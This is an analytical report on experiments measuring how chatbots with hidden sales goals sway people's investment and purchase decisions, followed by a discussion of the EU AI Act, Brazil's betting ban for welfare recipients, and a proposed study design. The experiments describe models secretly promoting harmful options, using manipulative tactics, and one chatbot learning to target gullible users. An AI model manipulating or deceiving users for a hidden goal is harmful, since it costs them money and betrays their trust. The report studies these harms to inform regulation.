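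The largest of these experiments is Google DeepMind's evaluation of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, published in March 2026. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, with one study each on public policy, finance and health in each country. The finance task had 3,309 participants.

### A steady fund and a risky fund

Participants in the finance task believed they were testing an AI investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum ($1,000, £1,000 or ₹100,000) between two invented funds. In the British and American version, the steady fund might gain 8 percent in a good year and lose 2 percent in a bad one, while the risky fund might gain or lose 25 percent or more.

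About a third of the participants then read cards with three arguments for one fund and three against the other. Everyone else had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had secret instructions to promote one of the funds. For half of these people, the instructions also told Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other half, they told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. In every group, the favoured fund was the steady one for some people and the risky one for others.

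Participants then divided the sum again, and could ask to discuss their plan with a professional adviser. Finally, they received a bonus of $1 in the American version or £1 in the British version, which they could keep or stake on their plan. The researchers told them that a replay of past markets would double the stake, return it or halve it, but explained afterwards that there was no replay.

Akbulut and colleagues measured changes of mind in two ways. People who already leaned towards the promoted fund, or had no preference, counted as *strengthened* if they moved at least half of their remaining money into it, for example from 60 percent to 80 percent. People who had preferred the other fund counted as *flipped* if they finished with most of their money in the promoted one. The table gives the share of people with each outcome and the odds ratio compared with the cards, with its 95 percent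 interval.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference strengthened | 17% | 42%; 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 49%; 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Preference flipped | 35% | 62%; 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 65%; 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19%; 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 20%; 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Staked the bonus | 52% | 60%; 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 62%; 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |

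An odds ratio can make an effect look larger than it is. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. After reading the cards, 99 people had strengthened their preference and 489 had not, so the odds were 0.20. After talking to the model told to manipulate, 316 had and 328 had not, so the odds were 0.96, which is 4.76 times as high. But the share of people who strengthened their preference was only about three times as high (49 percent compared with 17).

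Both versions of the chatbot changed more minds than the cards did and led more people to stake their bonus. Neither clearly affected requests for an adviser. The instruction to manipulate clearly affected only strengthening, which rose from 42 to 49 percent (p = 0.016). So a dishonest seller might gain little by asking a model to manipulate customers, because giving it something to sell works almost as well.

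### Influence without clear harm

Akbulut and colleagues describe the AI as highly effective in finance and least effective in health, where it promoted food supplements. Part of this contrast arises because the cards did badly in finance, where they strengthened the preferences of 17 percent of people, compared with 58 percent in health. The model told to manipulate strengthened those of 49 percent in finance and 59 percent in health, so by this measure it looked better in finance only in comparison with the cards. Flips are better evidence that finance is different, since the same model flipped 65 percent of people in finance and 55 percent in health.

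No group talked to a neutral chatbot, so the results combine the effect of the hidden goal with the effect of having a conversation. A conversation lets people ask questions, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that it may have helped participants engage with the details of the funds.

The staked bonuses show that AI can affect what people do with a dollar, but they are weak evidence of harm, because staking was a good bet given what participants knew. If good and bad years are equally likely, $1 staked on the steady fund becomes $2 or stays at $1, an average of $1.50. On the risky fund it becomes $2 or 50 cents, an average of $1.25. People who kept their dollar gave up an expected gain for certainty. The measure also counted any stake, whichever fund the person's plan favoured.

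The researchers looked for eight manipulative tactics, including false promises of a reward, but counted them only in the conversations about public policy. In those conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained at least one tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it was given only a goal. People changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, perhaps because it used these appeals when people resisted. It remains unknown how often the model made false promises to sell a fund, and whether they worked.

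### What the Indian results show

Across the three subjects, results in India differed from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons pooled people who talked to AI with people who read cards, so they can't show whether AI manipulates people more easily in a poorer country. The article's only chart of results by country also pools the two groups.

The figures below, from two imaginary experiments, show why this matters. They give the percentage of people in each group who stake their bonus. Each experiment has one card group and two AI groups of equal size.

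| | After cards | After AI | Effect of AI | All groups pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: Britain | 20 | 30 | 10 | 27 |
| First experiment: India | 50 | 60 | 10 | 57 |
| Second experiment: Britain | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Second experiment: India | 10 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

In the first experiment, the two countries' pooled figures differ greatly, even though AI has the same effect in both. In the second, the pooled figures are identical, but AI has a large effect in India and none in Britain. Researchers can tell whether AI's effect differed only by measuring the gap between AI and cards in each country and comparing the two gaps.

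Indian participants might have behaved differently even without AI, for several reasons. The two funds were different, with possible gains of 12 and 30 percent. The bonus was also different. It was ₹180 according to the article's main text, but ₹60 (less than a US dollar) according to the participants' instructions, which gave ₹180 as the most they could earn in total. The researchers did not adjust the bonus to be the same share of income in each country. The instructions also described the risk differently. British and American participants read that they could lose half their stake, while Indian participants read that they could lose "part or all" of it, although the accompanying table showed a loss of half.

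Country is also a poor substitute for income, since an Indian crowdworker may be better off than most Indians. After the task, participants answered three standard questions about interest, inflation and spreading risk. Akbulut and colleagues don't report whether people who answered incorrectly were easier to steer, and the conversation could have changed some answers. Their published questions don't cover income, savings or debt. They didn't study the use of highly personalised techniques to exploit vulnerable people, which they leave to future research.

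DeepMind has released the materials for the experiments, so other researchers could fill some of these gaps. They could repeat the finance task, asking about savings before the conversation starts and including a neutral chatbot. The company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), cautions that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in real life.

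### When one fund is always worse

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) of the University of Bayreuth in Germany designed a choice with a right answer so that they could identify mistakes. Moving money from a steady fund to a risky one, by contrast, isn't necessarily a mistake.

Each participant received 100 units of experimental money in each of six rounds and decided how much of it to invest every time. They then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same imaginary market index. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9 percent of the final value. Provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3 percent of the final value. What a payment is worth at the end is

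(payment − fixed fee) × (1 − percentage fee) × market growth

Market growth is the same for both providers, so which one is better depends only on the size of the payment. Provider A is better for payments of up to 66 units, and provider B for larger ones. The table gives the value of one payment before market growth.

| Payment | With provider A | With provider B | Lost by choosing the wrong one |
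|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11.83 | 8.73 | 26% |
| 30 | 25.48 | 23.28 | 9% |
| 50 | 43.68 | 42.68 | 2% |
| 100 | 89.18 | 91.18 | 2% |

Because a fixed fee takes a larger share of a small payment, the same bad advice can cost a small investor proportionally much more than a big one. The harm can therefore differ between investors even if they are equally easy to persuade. In the experiment, though, everybody had the same 100 units, so the people who invested little had chosen to.

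The sums were small. With average market growth, someone who invested everything would end up with about £2.54 from the better provider and 6 pence less from the worse one. Some participants may not have thought that worth careful study.

The advice came either from another person or from GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. A random draw decided which provider the adviser promoted. Human advisers earned a commission if they succeeded. The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better provider. Without advice, 63.7 percent did.

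| Adviser | When promoting the better provider | When promoting the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot improved choices by 24 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and worsened them by 29 points when it promoted the other. In both cases, it clearly influenced choices more than ordinary people did. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional. This experiment provides stronger evidence of harm than DeepMind's because every investor who followed the bad advice was certain to end up with less money.

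Influencing investors also took very little conversation. The researchers told the chatbot to reply in no more than three short sentences, and investors most often sent only one message. A fraudster might spend a week gaining Ben's trust before asking for a large sum, but a single chatbot answer may be enough to influence a choice he already intends to make.

Both people and chatbots relied mostly on arguments about fees. Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to rate how persuasive each conversation was, and the ratings statistically explained much of the chatbot's advantage. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results, a useful check because a model may prefer its own style of writing.

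### A warning that changed nothing

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. They didn't know which choice would earn it. Knowing about the bonus made no detectable difference to the chatbot's influence.

In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, by contrast, a short warning that models may be told to persuade made political chatbots less persuasive. The Bayreuth investors learned only that somebody had a financial interest. Greubel and colleagues note that disclosure also had no significant effect in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, where some people learned that the chatbot was promoting sponsored books. Small print saying that a company may earn commission would probably have little effect on Ben.

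Customer satisfaction is also a poor way to detect bad advice. Investors rated the neutral chatbot's advice 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The difference is statistically clear, but most people who receive bad advice would not know that others were slightly happier with theirs.

### Financial knowledge and susceptibility

Greubel and colleagues compared people who invested at least 67 units, for whom provider B was better, with people who invested less. Those who invested more tended to have more financial knowledge and to be more willing to take risks. Without advice, 87.7 percent of them chose the better provider, compared with 28.1 percent of those who invested less. Bad advice from the neutral chatbot cut these figures to 48.4 and 15.8 percent. These falls of 39 and 12 percentage points could make people who knew more seem easier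 to mislead.

But most people in both groups chose provider B when left alone. Many may simply have picked the lower percentage fee, as Greubel and colleagues suggest, which happened to be right for the larger investors and wrong for the smaller. Bad advice told the larger investors to switch, while it told the smaller ones to do what most of them would have done anyway. It is fairer to compare how the two groups responded to the same recommendation:

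| | Chose A without advice | Chose A when the chatbot promoted it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested up to 66 units (A is better) | 28% | 74% | +46 points |
| Invested 67 units or more (A is worse) | 12% | 52% | +39 points |

The chatbot moved both groups by similar amounts, and the 7-point difference could easily be due to chance. Its recommendation helped the smaller investors and harmed the larger ones.

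The participants also answered four questions about finance, which give a more direct test. Among people who received bad advice from a chatbot, each extra correct answer was associated with a 5-point higher chance of choosing the better provider. Among those who received good advice, the score made no clear difference. These estimates suggest that the gap between the effects of good and bad advice narrows by about 6 points with each correct answer. A rough calculation puts this narrowing on the edge of statistical significance. If the pattern is real, someone with two correct answers would be about 13 points easier to steer than someone with four. However, the average score was 3.5 out of 4, so the study included few people with little financial knowledge.

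*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) also suggests that financial knowledge matters. An AI model told to argue against people's mistaken beliefs about money corrected many of those beliefs, and the effect lasted at least ten days. A model told only to discuss the mistaken belief did no better than leaving people to reflect on their own. The correction was larger among people who found the chatbot credible, and those with less financial knowledge tended to find it more credible. That trust would presumably make them easier to mislead, but it also means that an honest chatbot could help them most.

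The Bayreuth study recorded employment but not income. Among people who received bad advice from a chatbot, those without a job chose about as well as those in skilled trades. The margin of error was around 20 points, so the true difference could be large in either direction.

### Shopping with an assistant that has a hidden goal

Unemployment appears to matter more in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 233 people. About half of them made imaginary purchases, choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The others dealt with emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend.

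Each purchase had one sensible option and three harmful ones. The first looked like a common online scam, with a low price, few or no reviews and a product available only for pre-order. The second cost more than the budget allowed. The third was cheap at first but came with subscription fees that eventually exceeded the budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated them again. Some had a neutral assistant, while others had one with a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option.

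People switched to a harmful option in 61 percent of purchases with the hidden-goal assistant and 28 percent with the neutral one. The article's abstract gives 62 and 36 percent instead, so the hidden goal added between 26 and 33 percentage points. Some of the people who switched had already preferred a different harmful option, so not every switch was away from a good choice. Giving another assistant a list of established psychological tactics did not increase the rate of harmful switches (60 percent), much as the instruction to manipulate added little in DeepMind's finance task.

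In the shopping task, 87 percent of people described the hidden-goal assistant as helpful, and only 13 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. That share was 29 percent for the assistant that also had the list of tactics. A seller who uses well-known tricks may therefore gain nothing from them and be easier to catch.

Sabour and colleagues report that unemployed people tended to make worse purchasing decisions than people in full-time work, and suggest financial strain as a reason. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and employment status was one of many characteristics they examined. They also combined the results from all three assistants, so their analysis can't show whether the hidden goal influenced unemployed people more than others. Unemployed people might have made worse decisions with the neutral assistant too.

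Participants made imaginary purchases with a fixed budget, so those who were unemployed did not need money of their own. The researchers excluded people who reported a physical or mental illness, to protect them from distress. That was reasonable, but it may have removed some people under financial stress. The researchers did not list income among the participants' characteristics.

### Personal details in investment advice

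In political trials, giving a model a profile of the person did little to make it more persuasive. A small experiment suggests that personal details may matter more when the subject is money. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical companies' shares as investments, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The chatbot adapted its tone to some participants' personalities, fitted its arguments to others' values and personal circumstances, did both for some, and did neither for the rest.

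Adapting the tone had no reliable effect. Tailoring the arguments to the person raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 percent, and roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the chatbot's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). Participants felt more influenced, but didn't rate the chatbot as more correct or trustworthy.

Good financial advice should take account of a person's circumstances. Someone close to retirement, for example, has more reason to avoid risk. But the researchers had assigned the chatbot's ranking in advance, without considering who would receive it, and the chatbot then used personal details to justify it. Someone selling a fake trading program could use personal details in the same way.

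Rahman and colleagues also found signs that people with less investment experience were more susceptible, though they did not plan this as a main test. The three shares were about equally good, so following the chatbot did no measurable harm. Each of the four groups had only 60 people, so the true effect of personalisation could be much smaller or larger than the estimate.

Talking to an AI model doesn't always change what people do with money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and others had no discussion. Neither kind of conversation changed how much they gave. The researchers had told everyone, truthfully, that the study involved no deception, whereas in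 the experiments on funds and purchases the model secretly promoted one option.

The type of decision may matter too. People usually have some idea of how generous they want to be, but few can tell at a glance which of two unfamiliar funds will cost them less. Ben knows how much rent he owes, but he has no experience of trading programs to compare with what a chatbot tells him.

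## Laws that protect people by economic situation: the EU and Brazil

Ordinary fraud law already covers Ben's fake trading program, because its promises are false. The American cases against Click Profit and Publishing.com were also based on misleading promises, so the regulator did not need to show that the customers were poor.

Two newer measures do depend on a person's economic situation. The European Union forbids companies to use AI to exploit people in certain kinds of hardship. Brazil's rule instead restricts poor customers, barring people who receive certain welfare benefits from betting online.

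### The EU ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans selling or using an AI system that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that violate the ban can face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

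In *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission explains how it reads these words. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

In the guidelines, a "specific" situation means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable social or economic group, such as people in extreme poverty. The category mainly covers lasting conditions, but temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness may also count. Loneliness and grievances do not, because anyone can experience them. So Ben might qualify if he had large debts, but a well-paid man who feels poorer than his neighbours would not. Inexperience with digital services does not qualify by itself, although disadvantaged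 people often have lower digital literacy, according to the guidelines. This article would not protect a prosperous farmer with his first smartphone unless he was also old or disabled.

Several of the European Commission's examples concern money. One is an algorithm that aims adverts for predatory financial products at people in dire financial trouble who live in low-income postcodes. Another is a system that promotes deceptive investment schemes to older people. But a bank's AI system may take a customer's economic situation into account if it complies with other laws and is designed to protect and support vulnerable people. Choosing customers by their brand of phone or how often they travel also falls outside the ban, even though these details can reflect income.

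Material distortion means a substantial effect on what people do. Article 5(1)(a), which covers manipulation and deception of anyone, applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) has no such condition, because the Commission assumes that vulnerable people already have less of this ability. That assumption fits young children better than people in debt, since the research on scarcity found at most a small effect of money worries on thinking. Leaving out the condition is still useful, because the ban may then protect someone who fully understood an offer and accepted it out of need.

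Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A loss that most people could absorb may be significant for someone in hardship.

### A trading course for people in debt

Suppose a company sells an online trading course for €900, payable in instalments. Its AI system finds people who have been reading about debt relief and writes each one an advert about getting out of debt. Everything in the advert is accurate, including a statement that most students lose money when they trade.

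The advert in the example is accurate because a false one would be easier to challenge legally. An advert that invented profits could break Article 5(1)(a) whatever the buyers' finances, and could also break EU consumer law, which does not require significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) therefore adds the most protection when an offer is honest but takes advantage of someone's circumstances.

An authority would first have to show that the system exploited debt. The company could reply that it was looking for people interested in extra income, many of whom happened to owe money. Its targeting settings and advert texts might show otherwise, but the company holds both. The system may also have found indebted people without being told to, by learning who tended to buy. Williams and colleagues' chatbot similarly learned to single out its most gullible simulated users.

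The European Commission says that a system with an unintended bias against poor people does not automatically exploit them. But it may count as exploitation if a company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against them and is likely to cause them significant harm, and does nothing about it. This could discourage companies from measuring effects by group, since the results would give them that knowledge. However, ignorance is not a complete defence, because the ban also covers unintended effects and the Commission's guidelines take into account whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

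The authority would then have to show that the advert distorted behaviour. Suppose the company had shown a plain advert to some people, chosen at random, and the debt-themed advert to others. These invented figures give the number of buyers per 1,000 people:

| | Plain advert | Debt-themed advert | Extra buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in debt | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| People not in debt | 20 | 25 | 5 |

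The debt-themed advert produces 15 more extra buyers per 1,000 among people in debt than among others. This suggests that being in debt makes people more responsive to the advert, although something that often accompanies debt, such as low education, could be the real reason. Of the 60 indebted buyers, 40 would have bought the course anyway, and nobody can tell which 40, so no single buyer could prove that the advert's theme made the difference.

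Evidence about the whole group might be enough, because the guidelines accept a plausible causal link and do not require the effects to have fully materialised. But they give no figure for a substantial effect, and a court could decide that 20 extra buyers in 1,000 are too few. The guidelines also say authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, which favours the company in a close case.

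The last difficulty would be showing significant harm. Another €900 of debt is plausibly significant for someone who already can't meet loan payments, and trading losses could follow. The company might answer that it offers refunds, that some students do well, or that a buyer's trouble came from losing a job. The guidelines exclude harm from outside causes that a company could not reasonably foresee.

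### Enforcement and the code for AI developers

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Some governments were slow to prepare. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. By early December 2026 no authority appeared to have announced a case under Article 5(1)(b).

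Most of the member states that the Commission consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, partly because they had so little experience with it. The EU still amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment added two bans, which took effect on 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. Neither ban concerns financial exploitation. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

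The EU also has a voluntary code for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every company that signs its safety chapter to assess four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; and loss of human control over AI. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and lists personalised targeting as one of the methods.

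The definition mentions exploitation based on "protected characteristics", but poverty may not be one of them. The Commission's guidelines describe age and disability as protected grounds in EU discrimination law, but say only that economic situation overlaps with other grounds, such as ethnic origin.

The code does not require companies to report results separately for different groups of people. Companies must give the EU's AI Office all relevant test results and explain how a model's scores compare with those of humans, other versions of the model and other test settings. They may survey vulnerable groups, but the code suggests this only as one of several ways to gather background information. A company could therefore report a small average effect on users without checking whether people in debt were easier to persuade.

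The code's rules on serious incidents do require companies to report the harm and "the victim or affected group". These reports come after the harm has happened, and monitoring after release could reveal a problem sooner. At a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office explained to companies how data on real use can support risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such data would rarely include a user's bank balance, but many people mention rent or debts in their conversations.

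### Brazil's ban on betting by welfare recipients

Brazil's rule began in the courts. In November 2024, Justice Luiz Fux of the Supreme Court ordered the government to stop people from betting with money from Bolsa Família or BPC. The central bank had already estimated that families on Bolsa Família sent R$3 billion to betting firms in a month. Fux's reason was that existing protection was evidently insufficient, as quoted in Congresso em Foco's *Fux determina que governo impeça o uso de benefícios sociais em apostas*. The full court upheld the order unanimously the next day (Cavalcante, 2024, *STF mantém proibição de benefícios sociais em bets*).

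The order applied to benefit money, which is hard to trace. For example, a mother who buys food with her benefit can bet with wages she would otherwise have spent on food. In April 2025 the government announced that it would ban all recipients, about 20 million people, from online gambling, according to SoloAzar's *Brazilian government to ban online gambling for "Bolsa Família" and BPC beneficiaries* (2025). This ban is much wider because it would also stop recipients from betting with money they have earned.

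The finance ministry issued the detailed rules on 30 September 2025. Licensed betting firms must look up each customer's tax number in a government database called Sigap. Particle.news' *Brazil Mandates CPF Checks to Bar Social-Benefit Recipients From Online Bets* reports that they must check when a customer registers and at the customer's first login each day, and recheck all users at least every 15 days. If the database shows that a customer receives either benefit, the firm must cancel any open bets, close the account within three days and return the balance. Money that a firm can't return goes to two public funds after 180 days.

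The betting industry challenged the rules. On 19 December 2025, Fux told firms to reopen accounts they had closed but kept the ban on new ones until a hearing in February 2026, according to Particle.news' *Fux Halts Account Closures for Social‑Benefit Users on Betting Sites*. What the hearing decided about existing accounts is unclear. In May 2026, Brazil's finance ministry described the system as a way to prevent recipients from opening accounts and from placing bets (Ministério da Fazenda, 2026).

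By August 2026 firms had blocked more than 3 million recipients. This shows that the checks work, but recipients may not be betting less, since they can still use unlicensed sites. For example, a woman who bets R$100 a month on a licensed site that returns 93 percent on average loses R$7. If an unlicensed site returns only 80 percent (an invented figure), she would lose R$20 by betting the same amount there. At those rates, the ban reduces recipients' total losses only if less than 35 percent of the blocked money moves to unlicensed sites. The government has also tried to cut off unlicensed sites' payments. *Decreto 13.033, de 19 de junho de 2026* sets out how officials can identify these operators' bank accounts and have them blocked.

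The rule also creates a privacy risk, because it gives betting firms information that could be used to exploit the poor people it is meant to protect. The ministry says that it does not suspend users itself, and that the database lets firms identify recipients and block them. Agência Pública, the Brazilian news site that published the statement, compared this to putting a fox in the henhouse. From each match, a firm learns that a particular person is poor and interested in gambling. A dishonest employee could sell a list of these people to a lender or an unlicensed site, which could then write adverts for them. There is no evidence that this has happened. Firms would learn less if the database showed only that a customer was not allowed to bet, and gave the same result for people who had asked to be barred.

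The ban also stops people who may be betting sensibly. A benefit recipient can't legally bet R$10 on a football match for fun, while a worker who earns slightly too much to qualify for benefits may bet his rent. The rule restricts many small bettors to reach a minority who bet heavily. Its defenders can reply that the benefit is meant to pay for essentials, and that betting losses also hurt children, who have no say. But if Brazilians bet for the same reasons as the men in Kampala, some are trying to raise a lump sum, and the ban gives them no other way to get one.

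### The evidence each law requires

An EU authority needs evidence about a particular AI system, including whom it reached, how it changed their behaviour and what harm followed. Measuring effects separately for people with and without debts could decide the case. If the debt-themed advert had produced 20 extra buyers per 1,000 in each group, it would be harder to argue that the advert exploited debt, even if only the indebted buyers suffered serious harm. The guidelines say Article 5(1)(a) should take precedence when a technique works regardless of people's vulnerabilities, but that rule requires subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. An accurate advert that persuades everyone equally but seriously harms only people in debt might therefore escape both that ban and the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities.

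Published research would help the authority only a little, because few experiments on AI persuasion have recorded participants' savings or debt. The best evidence would probably come from the seller or the advertising platform, which may already have tested different adverts on randomly chosen users.

To apply the ban, a Brazilian betting firm needs only a customer's tax number and an answer from the database. It does not have to establish whether the customer saw an advert, misunderstood the odds or lost any money. Firms can therefore apply the rule to millions of people every day, while a European authority has to investigate one system at a time. To judge whether the Brazilian ban does any good, researchers would need to know, besides who receives benefits, how much recipients still bet on unlicensed sites and whether their debts and spending on food have changed compared with those of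 families just above the income limit.

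## How an evaluation could measure unequal harm

An EU authority would need evidence of whether an AI system persuades people under financial stress more easily than it persuades others. This section proposes a study to produce that evidence. Nobody has run the study, and all its results are invented.

The closest existing model for such an evaluation is *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gave some members of a representative sample of American adults a three-minute lesson on investment fraud. They then showed everyone both fraudulent and legitimate offers, and did so again six months later. The experiment didn't involve AI, and its main results don't compare richer and poorer people, but its methods suit the question well.

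### Three kinds of message and two offers

The proposed study would recruit people under financial stress and people who are financially secure, then randomly split each group into thirds. One third would get a human-written advert for an offer. Another third would talk to a chatbot instructed to promote the offer but given no information about them. The rest would talk to the same chatbot after it had been given a few facts about their work, household and plans.

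Each participant considers two offers, a day apart and in random order. Both require putting in half of a cash bonus for a week. The good offer is a savings match that really adds 40 percent. The bad one is a "guaranteed" trading program that promises to triple the money, names no licensed company and has a withdrawal fee in the small print that would leave almost nothing. A random draw at the end decides which choice counts, so that people don't turn down the second offer because they have already put money into the first.

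The evaluation includes the good offer because an increase in people accepting the bad one could mean two things. The invented figures illustrate how stressed people might respond.

| Stressed people who accept | Without AI | With AI, if it makes them more open | With AI, if it makes them less discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad offer | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Good offer | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| d′ | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.25 |

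A study that tested only the bad offer couldn't distinguish between the last two columns. The measure of discernment from the Kenyan test, d′, barely changes if the chatbot makes people more open to every offer, but falls by more than half if it makes them worse at telling good offers from bad.

The good offer has to benefit both groups. Burke and colleagues copied their legitimate offer from a large brokerage firm, but an investment that suits Ann could be a mistake for Ben, whose rent is due. A one-week savings match paid from a bonus should suit them both.

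Comparing the sales pitch with a neutral chatbot would separate the effect of the pitch from the effect of having a conversation. The DeepMind finance task had no neutral chatbot, and adding one would require about 5,000 more participants.

### Deciding in advance who counts as stressed

Researchers can measure financial stress in many ways, and if they try enough of them, one will probably show a difference by chance. With five unrelated measures and no true difference, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. Researchers should therefore choose one main measure and register it before collecting data.

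The registry entry for the American fraud study, Burke and Perez-Arce (2019), listed a comparison between age groups. The 2021 paper instead compares people by cognitive ability and financial literacy, which earlier research had linked to fraud. That choice is reasonable, but such results are less certain than those of a comparison named in advance.

A good main measure would be whether people could pay an unexpected bill equal to a week's typical household spending from their own money. Unlike a fixed sum such as $400, this amount means roughly the same thing in different countries. The researchers should also record the exact amount people could find, so that they can check the result without splitting people into two groups. The mall experiments were criticized partly for using such a split. Feeling poor, low education and digital inexperience need separate questions, since each could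 cause a gap in harm on its own.

These questions should come at least a month before the offers, in a survey that also covers other subjects. That way, the offers can't affect the answers, and people are less likely to be thinking about their debts when they talk to the chatbot.

### Recruiting people who are new to digital services

Most experiments on AI persuasion recruit from online panels. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) had 1,035 British and American participants from one such panel, and 72 percent of them used AI frequently or daily.

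Burke and colleagues used the Understanding America Study, a panel that selects people by home address and gives those without internet access a tablet, a connection and training. The panel therefore includes people whom online recruitment would miss. But someone who has had training and answered surveys for two years is no longer a beginner, so the proposed study should test people soon after they join.

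Where many people lack an address or a phone of their own, interviewers would have to visit them. They could bring a phone, speak the local language and let people listen instead of read. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people spoke with a language model through automatic transcription and computer-generated speech, so using voice is technically feasible. The human-written advert would also need to be recorded, or the comparison would partly reflect the difference between speech and text.

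A model may also be better at English than at Hausa or Luganda. If a chatbot persuades few people because its grammar is bad, researchers could mistake the result for resistance to AI. Native speakers should rate the conversations, and the researchers should repeat the test when the model gets better at the language.

Because the study's invitation offers money to strangers, people who distrust such offers may decline, which would leave a sample that is easier to persuade than the population. An introduction from a clinic or local organisation that people already know would help. Researchers should also compare those who refuse with those who take part, at least by age, sex and neighbourhood.

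### Beliefs, choices and follow-up

For each offer, Burke and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest, "assuming you had the money available". They also asked people to divide 20 balls, each representing a 5 percent chance, among five outcomes ranging from losing most or all of their money to making a lot.

The balls would be especially useful with people like Ben. If he puts fifteen of them on losing money and still accepts, he understands the risk and is gambling because he needs the income. If he puts only two there, the advert has misled him. Asking whether he remembers details such as the fee or the missing licence would help check this.

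Immediately after the lesson, willingness to invest in the fraudulent offers was about 3.1, compared with 5.4 among people who had no lesson. The difference was much smaller for the legitimate offer (about 4.7 compared with 5.1). Six months later the benefit had disappeared, except among people who had received a reminder after three months. Those who got the reminder scored 5.2 for the fraudulent offers, compared with 5.8 among people who had no lesson, and were no less willing than others to accept legitimate ones. Even then, people in every group liked the fraudulent offers more than the legitimate ones.

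Almost all the lasting benefit went to people with higher cognitive ability or financial literacy, a difference the average does not show. Among the third with the lowest cognitive scores, those who had only read the text rated the probability of losing money in the frauds 5.9 percentage points lower than those who had no lesson. The text may have harmed them, so protective messages need to be tested group by group, as persuasive ones do.

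The proposed study would use the choice about the bonus, rather than ratings, as its main outcome, because a change of opinion doesn't reliably lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but the versions that raised support for the petition the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

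Five dollars means more to someone under financial stress than to someone who is financially secure. Suppose that stressed participants typically earn $50 a day and secure ones $200. Researchers could randomly give people in both groups a bonus of $10 or $40, so that half the bonus is $5 or $20. They could then compare the groups at the same sum, and also at the same share of a day's income, because a tenth of a day's income is $5 for the stressed group and $20 for the secure one. If they instead scaled the bonus to income, they would lose the comparison at equal sums and would pay richer people more for the same work.

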